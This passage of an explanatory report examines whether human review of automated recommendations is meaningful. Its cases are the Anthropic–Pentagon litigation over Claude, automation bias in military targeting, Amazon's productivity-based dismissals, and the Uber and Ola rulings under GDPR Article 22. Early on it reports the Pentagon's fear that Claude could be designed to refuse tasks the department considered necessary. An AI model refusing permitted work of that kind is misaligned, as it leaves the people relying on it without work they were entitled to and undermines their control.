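On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. The Pentagon had justified the designation with a four-page memorandum, in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement.

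On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled two to one for the Pentagon under the other statute. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary. The company's good intentions made no difference, because the statute's application depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her view that the statute does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

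The majority said it had "no quarrel" with the California ruling, so the two decisions can coexist. The Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, and other federal agencies can still buy it.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

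The government also cited Claude's opacity. Michael's memorandum described "a black box controlled by a hostile party". Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, and that Judge Gregory Katsas called it unpredictable. In California, however, the government conceded that Claude is technically no riskier than other models of its kind. If Claude's unpredictability is a reason for caution, officers should be equally cautious about recommendations from competitors' models.

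### Why the ban leaves recommendations untouched

Anthropic's and the Pentagon's stated aims on autonomous weapons were closer than the lawsuits suggest. Anthropic wrote in February that current AI is "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* quotes Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell as saying the department did not want to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement". The two sides disagreed mainly about who should set the limit and whether it belonged in a contract.

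Neither position deals with a person who approves whatever the model recommends. Suppose Claude ranks a hundred sites and an officer approves them all within five minutes. A person has authorised every strike, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons does not apply. Anthropic's concern about reliability still applies, because a model that would choose the wrong building by itself can also recommend it to an officer. Her approval makes the strikes safer only if she can notice the mistake.

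Claude may already have had such a role. Lyngaas's sources said that AI tools including Claude flagged potential targets during the Iran war, though other accounts describe a smaller role for Claude. Flagging targets for a commander would have fit within Anthropic's two limits. The company's policy for the Pentagon expressly allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, and Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to particular military operations.

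Anthropic had good reason to choose a ban on a category of weapon over a standard for reviewing recommendations. It cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it could not have judged whether an officer reviewed a recommendation properly. A ban is also easier to write into a contract and to obey. The Pentagon can see how its officers work and could set a standard of review itself. An "all lawful uses" clause does not supply one, because the law sets no explicit limits on where commanders may use AI in targeting. How carefully anyone must check a recommendation then depends on the duty to verify.

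### Control before deployment

Some of the strongest arguments against insisting on human approval are based on the idea that people must control the use of force but can do so in advance, by testing the system, limiting where and when it operates, and defining what it may attack. On this view, a last-minute approval adds little if the approver knows less than the people who set those limits. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's conditions for meaningful human control and the directive both allow control in advance.

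The loss of the Tornado supports the argument. Engineers and commanders could have narrowed Patriot's overly broad criteria before the war, but the crew had no independent way to check the result. In missile defence, therefore, setting good limits beforehand may protect friendly aircraft better than having an operator approve each shot.

Language models also undergo tests before the military uses them. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version of Claude with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare its answers with those of people. A deployed version does not change by itself, so the results stay valid as long as the tasks and data resemble those in the test.

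That condition is hard to meet in war, and Patriot did not meet it in the crowded skies over Iraq. Under the current directive, a weapon that has passed a senior review needs another review if its intended environment or targets change substantially. This sensible safeguard does not apply to weapons exempt from the review or to software outside the directive.

Testing also measures how often a system makes mistakes, but it can't identify which future recommendations will be wrong. If testers checked 300 recommendations and found no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, which would mean ten wrong targets on a list of 1,000. The Israeli check on a sample of Lavender's names had the same limit.

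This may be acceptable for an incoming missile, because the sensors observe the target directly, waiting could be fatal, and nobody can spend an hour investigating each track. A building on a target list is different, because someone can look at a recent image of it. No test of Maven before the war could have revealed that a particular naval facility had become a school.

Controls set before a system is used can replace an operator's approval of each shot when the system has passed realistic tests, its surroundings have not changed and there is no time for a further check. When targets come from a list prepared beforehand, each one must still be verified. Someone other than the final approver could do this, such as an analyst working a week earlier, if the approver can see what the analyst checked and when.

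### Human judgment in the UN weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years in Geneva, under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to CNAS (2023), an American think tank, the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been central to the US position there, and changing it in the Pentagon's directive would have been very significant. A draft under negotiation in 2025 used a related phrase, "context-appropriate human judgement and control". "Control" requires more than an opportunity to think, but the draft's phrase, like the Pentagon's, leaves open what counts as appropriate.

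Automation bias makes that question harder to avoid. An operator who decides that the software is usually right and approves its next recommendation can be exercising judgment in the ordinary sense. A treaty or directive meant to prevent this would have to specify what the operator must be able to check. It would also have to cover software that recommends targets to people, because a rule limited to weapons that act alone would not apply to an officer who approves every name on a list.

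## Amazon: productivity scores and dismissal

Unlike an officer reviewing a target, a manager deciding whether to dismiss a worker can ask the worker what happened. In Amazon's warehouses, software measures how fast employees work and how long they pause, and generates warnings that a supervisor can stop. Amazon's contract drivers have had far less contact with supervisors, and some learned from an automated email that they had lost their work.

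### The Baltimore letter

In a September 2018 letter to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that handles complaints of unfair labour practices, a lawyer for Amazon described the company's warehouse system. Lecher (2019) made the letter public in *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees*, and JD Supra's *Welcome to the Machine(s)* quotes the main passage. The system tracks each worker's rate and issues warnings and termination notices for low productivity or quality "without input from supervisors". A notice expires if nobody gives it to the worker within 14 days. Amazon can exempt workers who were slowed by a lack of work or a mechanical fault. Managers can override a notice if the system applied a policy incorrectly, but they have no control over the target rates.

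By this account, a manager could cancel a warning because a conveyor had broken down, but not because she thought the target was too high or that a slower worker who trained new colleagues was worth keeping.

CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* reports that the Baltimore warehouse dismissed about 300 full-time workers, roughly 10 per cent of its staff, for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. Amazon confirmed to Business Insider that about 300 people had left for productivity reasons, and said that terminations at the warehouse had fallen over two years.

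Amazon disowned the rest of the lawyer's account. KUOW's *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot* reports that the company called it "absolutely not true" that an automatic system terminates employees, and said it was correcting the record with the Board. The lawyer's account had helped Amazon's defense in the Board case, where the worker claimed that Amazon had fired her for complaining about a manager, because a supervisor who had no input could not have retaliated. In public, Amazon had to answer the charge that it fired people without human involvement.

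The two versions are partly compatible, since software can generate every notice while managers cancel some. But neither gives the number that managers cancelled, so it is impossible to tell how often the power to cancel made a difference.

### What a warehouse manager had to find out

Amazon's *Accumulated TOT Guidelines* (2023), internal rules for the Staten Island warehouse JFK8, describe a more thorough review. TOT stands for "time off task". The software adds up every gap of at least five minutes in which an employee is away from her assigned work, and the manager subtracts time for breaks and meetings. On each shift, the manager speaks to the person with the highest total and asks about "true barriers", such as an error in the tracking of her work. The time that remains determines the penalty:

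| Idle time in one day | No earlier warning in 12 months | On a first warning | On a final warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–59 minutes | First written warning | Final warning | Dismissal |
| 60–119 minutes | Final warning | Final warning | Dismissal |
| 120 minutes or more | Dismissal | Dismissal | Dismissal |

Before a final warning or a dismissal, the manager had to involve the human resources department, hold the conversation in an office and take a written statement. Human resources then had to approve the notice. Employees who had worked for Amazon for 90 days could appeal against some penalties to the site leader or to a panel made up mostly of fellow workers, but agency workers could not.

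These rules gave the reviewers causal power and a way to learn what the scanner had missed, two of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for effective oversight. In practice, it was difficult to reconstruct the day. An employee with 65 minutes of idle time in gaps of five to ten minutes would have to explain between seven and thirteen interruptions, perhaps during her next shift. If she said a scanner had failed during one of them, the manager would need a fault record or a witness to confirm it.

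Amazon issued more than 13,000 "disciplines" at its Staten Island warehouse in the year to April 2020, when the site had about 5,300 employees, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Star Vision News. That is about 36 a day. The term covers warnings, suspensions and firings, according to Claims Journal. A big site has many managers, so the total does not prove that they reviewed cases carelessly. Amazon gave the Board scores of personnel files but called a demand for all the notices "unduly burdensome".

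Reuters' *Amazon issued 13,000 disciplinary notices at single U.S. warehouse* reports that Amazon said the notices did not reflect its current policies. In June 2021, it had begun averaging idle time over a longer, unspecified period before approaching employees. Amazon also acknowledged that some managers had punished workers they should have coached. In those cases, human involvement made the outcome harsher than Amazon intended.

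### Stephen Normandin

Drivers work away from any supervisor, so a score can almost entirely replace direct observation of their work. Stephen Normandin, a 63-year-old Army veteran, had delivered parcels in Phoenix as a contract driver for almost four years when Amazon dismissed him by automated email (Soper, 2021, *Amazon employee fired by a robot*, Bloomberg). He said Amazon had punished him for problems he could not control. According to a repost of the article, Stare Into The Lights My Pretties' *Fired by Bot at Amazon*, the company sent him to some apartment complexes before dawn, while the gates were still locked. Other drivers often made the same complaint. Giant Freakin Robot's *How Amazon Is Using Algorithms To Fire People* adds that drivers also lost credit when Amazon's parcel lockers failed to open.

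Normandin also disputed the assessment of his work. In Tribune's *When the Algorithm Is Your Boss* (2022), he says he always arrived early or on time and had "never missed a block" (a delivery shift he had booked).

A score may not distinguish between a parcel that a driver could not deliver because of a locked gate and one he never tried to deliver. To tell them apart, a reviewer would have needed to know when the gates opened, whether Normandin had gone there, and whether other drivers had failed at the same address. Amazon had set the delivery times, and if it also kept drivers' locations and past failures by address, a reviewer could have checked much of his explanation against company records. A locker fault might have appeared in a maintenance record. She would have had to ask him about anything else, such as an attempt to reach the customer.

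Someone may have reviewed the decision before the computer sent the automated email. But former managers told Bloomberg that Amazon had expected mistakes and decided it was "cheaper to trust the algorithms than pay people to investigate mistaken firings", provided it could easily replace the drivers (Bloomberg, quoted in KnowTechie's *Amazon is apparently firing its delivery drivers based on an algorithm*). Bloomberg interviewed 15 drivers and former managers, too few to estimate how often the scores were wrong.

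The former managers' explanation is plausible because Amazon pays for an investigation, while the driver bears most of the harm from a mistake. Giant Freakin Robot reports that disputing a dismissal cost drivers $200, and KnowTechie describes reaching anyone at Amazon as nearly impossible. A driver who cannot reach a person cannot supply the facts missing from his score. Amazon's 2019 denial of automatic firing was about warehouse employees, so it does not address the drivers' complaints.

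### The French fine

In France, the dispute was about how closely Amazon could monitor warehouse workers. CNIL's *Employee monitoring* (2024) explains why the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million on 27 December 2023. The authority objected to three measurements:

- an alert when an employee storing items scanned one less than 1.25 seconds after the last, which Amazon called the "Stow Machine Gun";
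- a record of each time a scanner was idle for ten minutes or more;
- a record of interruptions lasting between one and ten minutes.

The CNIL considered this monitoring excessive, partly because employees might have to justify even a very short pause. It also objected to Amazon keeping all the data and the resulting statistics for 31 days. It found other breaches in how Amazon informed temporary workers and in its video surveillance.

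Amazon won much of its appeal. On 23 December 2025 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, ruled that the measurements of work and inactivity were lawful and cut the fine to €15 million, as ACA-Europe's *Flash 1/26* (2026) reports. The court agreed with the CNIL that keeping all the indicators for 31 days was unlawful. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32m to €15m over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court found the scanning alert served to catch storage errors and did not force anyone to work at a set speed. The idle-time record began only after ten minutes, and the third measurement covered only the periods around scheduled breaks.

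Neither decision settled whether Amazon's managers reviewed the scores properly. *Employee monitoring*, a summary from the European Data Protection Board, lists provisions on the amount of data, the legal basis for using it, informing the people monitored, and security, but not the European rule on decisions made solely by automated means. A court can therefore accept the measurements without approving a dismissal based on them.

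The investigation found that supervisors saw idle time as a blue bar on a dashboard, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*. Amazon told the CNIL that the usual causes of idle time were a technical fault, a worwho needed help, and excessive unauthorised breaks. The bar looked the same in each case, though only the last was misconduct. Too much idle time, or a drop in weekly performance of more than 10 per cent, led to an "awareness letter" and a discussion about retraining, and disciplinary penalties could follow.

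Limiting how long Amazon keeps the data protects privacy but can make review harder. The CNIL thought weekly totals would be enough to assess employees, but a worker who wants to show that her scanner failed on Tuesday afternoon needs the detailed record. An employer could resolve this by deleting most of the data quickly and keeping the records used to justify any warning until the time for an appeal has passed.

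SecurityWeek reported that Amazon promised during the CNIL's proceedings to switch off the scanning alert and raise the idle-time threshold from 10 to 30 minutes. Since the December 2025 ruling, French data protection law no longer appears to require either change.

### Whether scores are fairer than supervisors

There is a serious argument that scoring makes evaluation more consistent and objective, and OECD's *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) cites both as potential benefits. A supervisor may forgive a friend's slow week but punish an equally slow week from someone who has complained about him. Software that applies the same target to both workers leaves him less room to do this. In 2018 and 2022, a court in Poznań, Poland, found that Amazon's evaluation of employees there was objective and fair.

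However, a common target is fair only if the score measures comparable work. Rozmysłowicz and Krzyżaniak (2023), in *Automated Processing of Data on Work Performance and Employee Evaluation*, explain why this is difficult at Amazon's Polish warehouses. Both worked in the Poznań warehouse and represent employees through a trade union, so they write as critics of the system. They report that the computer moves people between tasks with different quotas, sometimes without their noticing, and averages the results over a week. Workers may stop scanning to use the bathroom, but also to fetch a ladder for safety or help a recruit. The measurements capture less of the work in jobs that involve more useful tasks away from the scanner.

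Amazon also resets the productivity quota each month, to about the tenth percentile of recent results, the level that the slowest tenth of workers failed to reach. In theory everyone could beat last month's figure, but that would raise the next quota. Another Poznań court ruled against Amazon in 2019, and the appeal court agreed in 2020 that expecting a tenth of workers to fail, however diligent they were, "distorts the nature of the employment relationship". The lower court also found that recommendations for dismissal depended entirely on the number of negative reviews.

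Frequent reviews make luck more important. The software recommends dismissal after a fourth negative weekly review in a short period, and Amazon can go straight to that stage if a worker has already had six in a year. Suppose all workers were equally good, and each had a one in ten chance of missing the quota in any week through bad luck in the tasks they were assigned. Over 50 weeks, nearly four in ten would collect at least six negative reviews. In practice, slower workers will miss the quota more often, but a manager who sees only the number of negative reviews cannot tell how many were due to luck.

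Scoring does not eliminate favouritism either, because a manager still decides which excuses to accept. At JFK8, a manager could believe one worker's story about a broken scanner and reject another's. JD Supra warns that managers could discriminate when using their power to override notices. Removing that power would prevent this abuse, but would also leave errors caused by locked gates and broken scanners uncorrected. Employers could check for favouritism by recording why managers cancel warnings and comparing their decisions across workers.

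### How common such tools are

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, surveyed more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. The figures show the percentage whose firms had at least one tool of each kind:

| | Any tool | Instructing workers | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90 | about 90 | about 90 | about 90 |
| European average | 79 | 69 | 67 | 35 |
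| Japan | 40 | 25 | 32 | 11 |

The overall figures for the European countries ranged from 76 per cent in Italy to 81 per cent in France, with Germany and Spain both at 78 per cent. But the OECD's definition includes ordinary scheduling software and tools that don't use AI. Across all six countries, only 14 per cent of managers reported software for sanctioning poor performance, compared with 23 per cent for rewarding good performance. Systems like Amazon's are therefore less common than the overall figures suggest.

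A survey by the Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2024) found that around a third of working adults in the United States reported automated management of their tasks and schedules. Workers under more intensive productivity monitoring reported more anxiety, more pressure to work at an unsafe pace and more injuries. The survey cannot establish that the monitoring caused the injuries, since employers may monitor dangerous jobs more closely.

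In the OECD's survey, 60 per cent of managers thought the tools had improved their decisions. Yet 28 per cent of those using them said it was unclear who was accountable for a wrong decision, and 27 per cent said they could not follow the software's logic. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no effect or an increase. The survey recorded managers' opinions and did not check whether their decisions were right. Nearly 90 per cent said their firms had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, but the OECD wants more research into whether such measures work.

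## Uber and Ola: when a court called human review symbolic

Amazon's rules for its Staten Island warehouse required managers to ask a worker what had happened before penalising her. Uber also employed people to review cases its software flagged as possible fraud, but the drivers it accused lost their accounts without speaking to any of these reviewers. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted the reviews as meaningful human involvement. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that they were "much more than a purely symbolic act". The finding mattered because EU law gives people stronger rights when a decision is fully automated than when a person takes a meaningful part in it.

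### What Articles 22 and 15 require

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing a main source of income meets that test. Although Article 22 is worded as a right, the EU Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition, so a company can break it even if nobody objects.

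European regulators' guidelines address Green's worry about nominal reviewers. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the Uber and Ola judgments, explains that the guidelines count human involvement only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Sterz and colleagues call this authority causal power.

The GDPR allows solely automated decisions in three situations:

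- the decision is necessary for a contract with the person;
- EU or national law authorises the decision and provides safeguards;
- the person has explicitly consented.

If a company relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision, the person affected can demand human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A real human review before the decision takes the decision outside Article 22, while the chance of a review afterwards is a condition for making some automated decisions lawfully.

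Article 15 lets people ask a company what data it holds about them. Under paragraph 1(h), they can also ask whether the company makes automated decisions about them, and obtain "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences of those decisions. Without this information, a driver who wants to contest a decision has to guess what the company thinks he did.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 in a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The digital-rights group EDRi (2026) objected that this would weaken a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to let companies refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection, which could affect drivers who need their data for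 a lawsuit.

EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change to Article 22. In November 2026, the law firm Mills & Reeve still described the article as a right with three exceptions (*€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making*, 2026).

### From a fraud signal to a closed account

Uber uses software to look for signs that a driver is cheating. According to Reuters, these include unnecessary detours that inflate the fare and trips that a driver accepts without intending to complete. Both patterns can have innocent causes, such as a closed road or a passenger who cannot be found.

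According to a summary by the Dutch law firm De Clercq, Uber told the district court that a specialised team investigated the facts after such a signal, using internal protocols and its own experience. Uber said two team members had to agree before it deactivated an account. The case concerned four drivers, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021*. On 11 March 2021 the court accepted Uber's explanation and ruled that the decisions had involved meaningful human intervention. It still ordered Uber to disclose data about the alleged fraud, according to Fountain Court, the chambers of one of the drivers' lawyers.

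A few weeks earlier, the same court had reached the opposite result in a separate case, which it decided by default because Uber did not appear. It declared that Uber had dismissed drivers by solely automated means and ordered the company to reopen their accounts within a week (UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021)). The judge had no evidence from Uber about its review, so the judgment shows little about what Uber's reviewers did. ITV News' *Dutch court orders Uber to reinstate six drivers fired for app fraud* (2021) quotes Uber as saying it had known nothing of the case and would contest the judgment. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, said bailiffs had served the papers at Uber's headquarters.

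### Why the appeal court disagreed

On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal decided three linked cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, a competing taxi app. In the deactivation case, Uber again described a manual investigation, by a risk team based in Krakow. WageIndicator's *April 2023* gives the main facts that counted against the company:

- Uber had no personal contact with the drivers and did not hear their side.
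- It gave no examples or numbers of cases in which the team had contacted a driver after a temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account.

Uber had also told the drivers that its decision was final and that it would not reactivate their accounts, according to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. A driver with a good explanation therefore had no chance to give it before the decision and little chance of being heard afterwards.

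Turner (2023), one of the drivers' lawyers, stresses that the court rejected Uber's reliance on "humans in the loop". The court found that Uber had failed to show that the staff in Krakow had done enough, not that they had done nothing. The district court had accepted the same procedure, so the two courts differed mainly in the evidence they expected from the company. Uber continued to say that specially trained staff had reviewed the accounts. Training is relevant to whether staff are competent to review an accusation, but it does not show what they examined in a particular case.

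Suppose Uber's software flags a driver who drove 14 kilometres when the shortest route was 9. Two reviewers see the detour on the map and agree that it was fraud. If the passenger had asked to stop at a pharmacy, only the passenger or the driver could have told them. Requiring both reviewers to agree gives the driver little protection, because both lack the same information. The people who reviewed the Minab school's entry may have had a similar problem if they all consulted the same database.

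A reviewer does not always need to speak with the driver. If records showed one account carrying passengers in London and Lisbon at the same time, she could reasonably conclude that someone had shared or stolen it. She might still need to ask which, because a driver whose account was stolen is a victim. But when the accusation depends on the driver's intent, as when he accepts a trip and never completes it, a reviewer who does not ask him about it is mostly repeating the software's inference.

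Uber could have strengthened its case with records showing what the reviewers opened for each driver, which innocent explanations they considered and why they rejected them. It could also have reported how often the reviewers cleared a driver the software had flagged, as evidence that they could and did disagree with it.

### What Ola and Uber had to explain

The question was simpler at Ola, where the district court found in 2021 that an entirely automated system had made deductions from one driver's earnings, according to a press report republished by LatestLaws. The court ordered Ola to explain the logic behind them. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. The case also shows that Article 22 can apply when an automated system reduces a worker's pay, even if the worker keeps the job.

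Ola also had to give drivers access to anonymised passenger ratings and to the personal data used for their "fraud probability score", which estimates how likely a driver is to cheat, and their earnings profile, which influences who gets work. But the district court considered the drivers' request for all their personal data too general, and did not require Ola to change the format of what it provided (Eurofound).

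The drivers won more on appeal. The court treated the fraud probability score as an automated decision and held that Ola must give drivers enough information to understand the reasons for a decision. In the second Uber case, it applied Article 22 to the software that matches drivers with passengers and sets fares. Uber had to disclose the factors the software considered and their relative weight "at an aggregate level", which Metikoš interprets as a practical duty to explain. The court turned down one driver's request.

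These orders addressed a question that academics had already debated. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had claimed in 2017 that the GDPR contains no right to an explanation of a particular decision, and that a company need only describe in advance how its system generally works. Others, including Metikoš, argue that the right to contest a decision would be of little use to someone who doesn't know the grounds for it. A general statement that Uber's software "considers route and trip data" would not help the driver with the detour, who needs to know which trip made Uber suspicious.

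However, the Court of Appeal held that the right to an explanation applies only to solely automated decisions. Article 15(1)(h) refers to automated decision-making under Article 22 and requires an explanation "at least in those cases". The court acknowledged that the Dutch text could also cover decisions in which a person takes part, but relied on the English and French versions for a narrower reading. Metikoš answers that those versions are just as ambiguous, and points out that in 2020 Austria's data protection authority ordered an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

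Under the narrow reading, if Uber had proved that its staff examined each case properly, the drivers would have lost their right under this provision to learn how the software flagged them as suspicious. They would still have been entitled to their personal data. A conscientious reviewer partly makes up for this loss because she may correct the software's mistake. But if she misses it, the driver has less information with which to challenge the decision than he would have had without her.

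### When a score counts as the decision

In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice extended Article 22 to more decisions. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sends the scores to banks and other businesses. After a lender refused her a loan, a woman asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. The agency described its method in general terms but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only prepared information and that the lender made the decision.

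The court rejected this argument in *SCHUFA* (C-634/21). It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it to begin, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the applicant could not demand an explanation from SCHUFA, and the bank could not supply one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

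This changes what a company has to show when it claims that a human made the decision. A loan officer may have full authority to approve applicants with bad scores, but the score can still count as the decision if she rarely does so. The German court that referred the case noted that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was insufficient. The EU Court of Justice did not set a percentage, so courts have to decide case by case how much influence counts as strong.

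Reviewers may often agree with a score simply because it is accurate. *SCHUFA* does not require a court to rule this out, because a person can rely strongly on an accurate score too. The applicant gains the right to an explanation either way, which makes sense because a score that is usually right may still be wrong about her.

How the ruling applies within a single company is less certain. Uber's software raises the suspicion and Uber's staff act on it, so no separate agency withholds the explanation from the driver. A court could still apply the same reasoning, since the software's warning may determine the outcome as strongly as SCHUFA's score. Many employers buy scoring software from outside vendors, which puts them in a position closer to the banks'. If a manager dismisses nearly everyone a vendor's score ranks at the bottom, the vendor may be making an automated decision under the GDPR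 even though the manager signs the dismissal letter.

### Testing the secrecy and fraud arguments

Uber and Ola argued in Amsterdam that an explanation would expose their trade secrets. Dutch law allows a company to refuse an access request where this is necessary and proportionate to protect the rights of others. The Court of Appeal decided that withholding everything was neither, because the companies could give part of the information and still protect their algorithms. The court also rejected the argument that telling drivers about the fraud allegations would undermine the platforms' security, as Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* reports. (Despite that title, these cases were about data, not employment status.)

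The companies have a legitimate reason to hide how they detect fraud. If Uber told every driver that its software ignores detours of less than 20 per cent, a dishonest driver could overcharge passengers by adding 19 per cent to each trip. But a company usually has much less reason to hide what it accuses someone of doing. The driver in the earlier example can defend himself without knowing the threshold if Uber gives him the date and route of the suspicious trip and says that it considers the detour unnecessary.

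The two cannot always be separated. If software recognises fake GPS signals by a particular technical trace, naming the trace would help cheats remove it. In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice set out a procedure for such conflicts in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, which then declined to explain the assessment properly.

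The court held that a person can demand a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a detailed description of every computing step is not enough. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the outcome. For example, Uber might tell a driver that his account would have stayed open if he had cancelled three fewer trips. He could then check whether Uber had counted a cancellation that was the passenger's fault.

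Such an explanation would not reveal whether counting cancelled trips is a good way to detect fraud, and a dishonest driver would learn from it how many trips he could cancel without being flagged. A company that objects to disclosing this must submit the allegedly secret information to the regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the person's. A national law cannot automatically rule out access when a business claims a trade secret.

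This is better than letting the company judge its own claim, but it is slow for someone who has lost their income and hard to use without a lawyer. The London drivers had support from the App Drivers & Couriers Union.

Uber could have told its own employees in Krakow whatever it knew about why the software had flagged a driver, so keeping this information from drivers does not excuse weak review inside the company.

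The argument about fraud is strongest for temporary blocks. If someone steals a driver's account, passengers may be getting into a car with someone other than the registered driver, and waiting hours for a human review before blocking the account could put them in danger. An automatic block followed by a quick review would limit this risk. Inflated fares are less urgent, since Uber can refund a passenger later. Neither problem justifies closing an account permanently without a hearing, because nobody can use a blocked account to endanger or overcharge passengers while reviewers talk to the driver.

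### Penalties and the 2026 fine

After the drivers won their appeal, the Amsterdam District Court found on 5 October 2023 that Uber had still not complied with the order to explain its automated decisions to dismiss two of them, one from the UK and one from Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000, plus €4,000 for each additional day of delay, according to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. The union, which had brought the case with the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, adds that the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information in its own interest.

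A separate investigation led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 France's League of Human Rights complained to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The Dutch authority handled the case because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, which was just under 2 per cent of the company's worldwide turnover in 2025, according to Mills & Reeve. Reuters called it the second-largest fine yet under the GDPR.

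The authority found that Uber had used computers to temporarily suspend drivers for suspected fraud, and to suspend or permanently deactivate drivers with low customer ratings. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The authority found no human review, whereas the courts in the earlier case had to judge whether a review was good enough. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the violations, according to the European Data Protection Board's notice *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The authority also penalised Uber for telling drivers too little about the automated decisions.

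Uber disputes part of this. It told Reuters that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, that it never closed those accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That number excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud. If suspensions were as brief as Uber says, most of those drivers lost less than the 126 did, but there may have been far more of them. Uber has appealed, and no court had made a final decision by October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, notes that three earlier Dutch fines against the company were also unresolved.

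British drivers now depend on a different law, which since 2025 has allowed companies to make automated decisions on the basis of their own legitimate interests. EU law does not allow this. Companies in the UK must still inform the people affected and let them contest a decision before a human, so Mills & Reeve does not think the change would have made Uber's treatment of its drivers lawful. In the EU, the Platform Work Directive adds rules on human review for people who work through apps.

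Uber sets drivers' pay and chooses who is offered each trip far more often than it closes accounts. A foundation called WIE International argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when its software makes these decisions, and has brought a collective claim in the Netherlands for drivers in seven countries (WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*). Economists hired by the foundation estimate that 48 per cent of the drivers in a Dutch dataset came to earn less per hour, with an average loss of €7,508 a year. The estimate is provisional and comes from one side, and it implies that about half the drivers did not lose income. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

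A reviewer in Krakow could not practically approve every trip before a driver receives the offer, because the passenger is waiting. If the foundation wins, Uber would have to rely on one of the three exceptions or redesign the system. People could set and test the rules for pay and allocation in advance, and examine individual results when a driver complains. The complaint would still have to reach someone who can see why the software offered the driver less.

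## Laws on human review of management decisions in California and Europe

The Amsterdam courts had to decide what counts as real human involvement under a law that barely describes it. Newer laws are more specific. California's SB 947, signed by Governor Gavin Newsom on 30 September 2026, requires a person to corroborate some automated recommendations before an employer disciplines or dismisses anyone. EU rules for app-based work require a human to decide whether to close an account, and let the worker demand a review. But these laws specify who must review a decision in much more detail than what the reviewer must examine.

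### From the vetoed bill to SB 947

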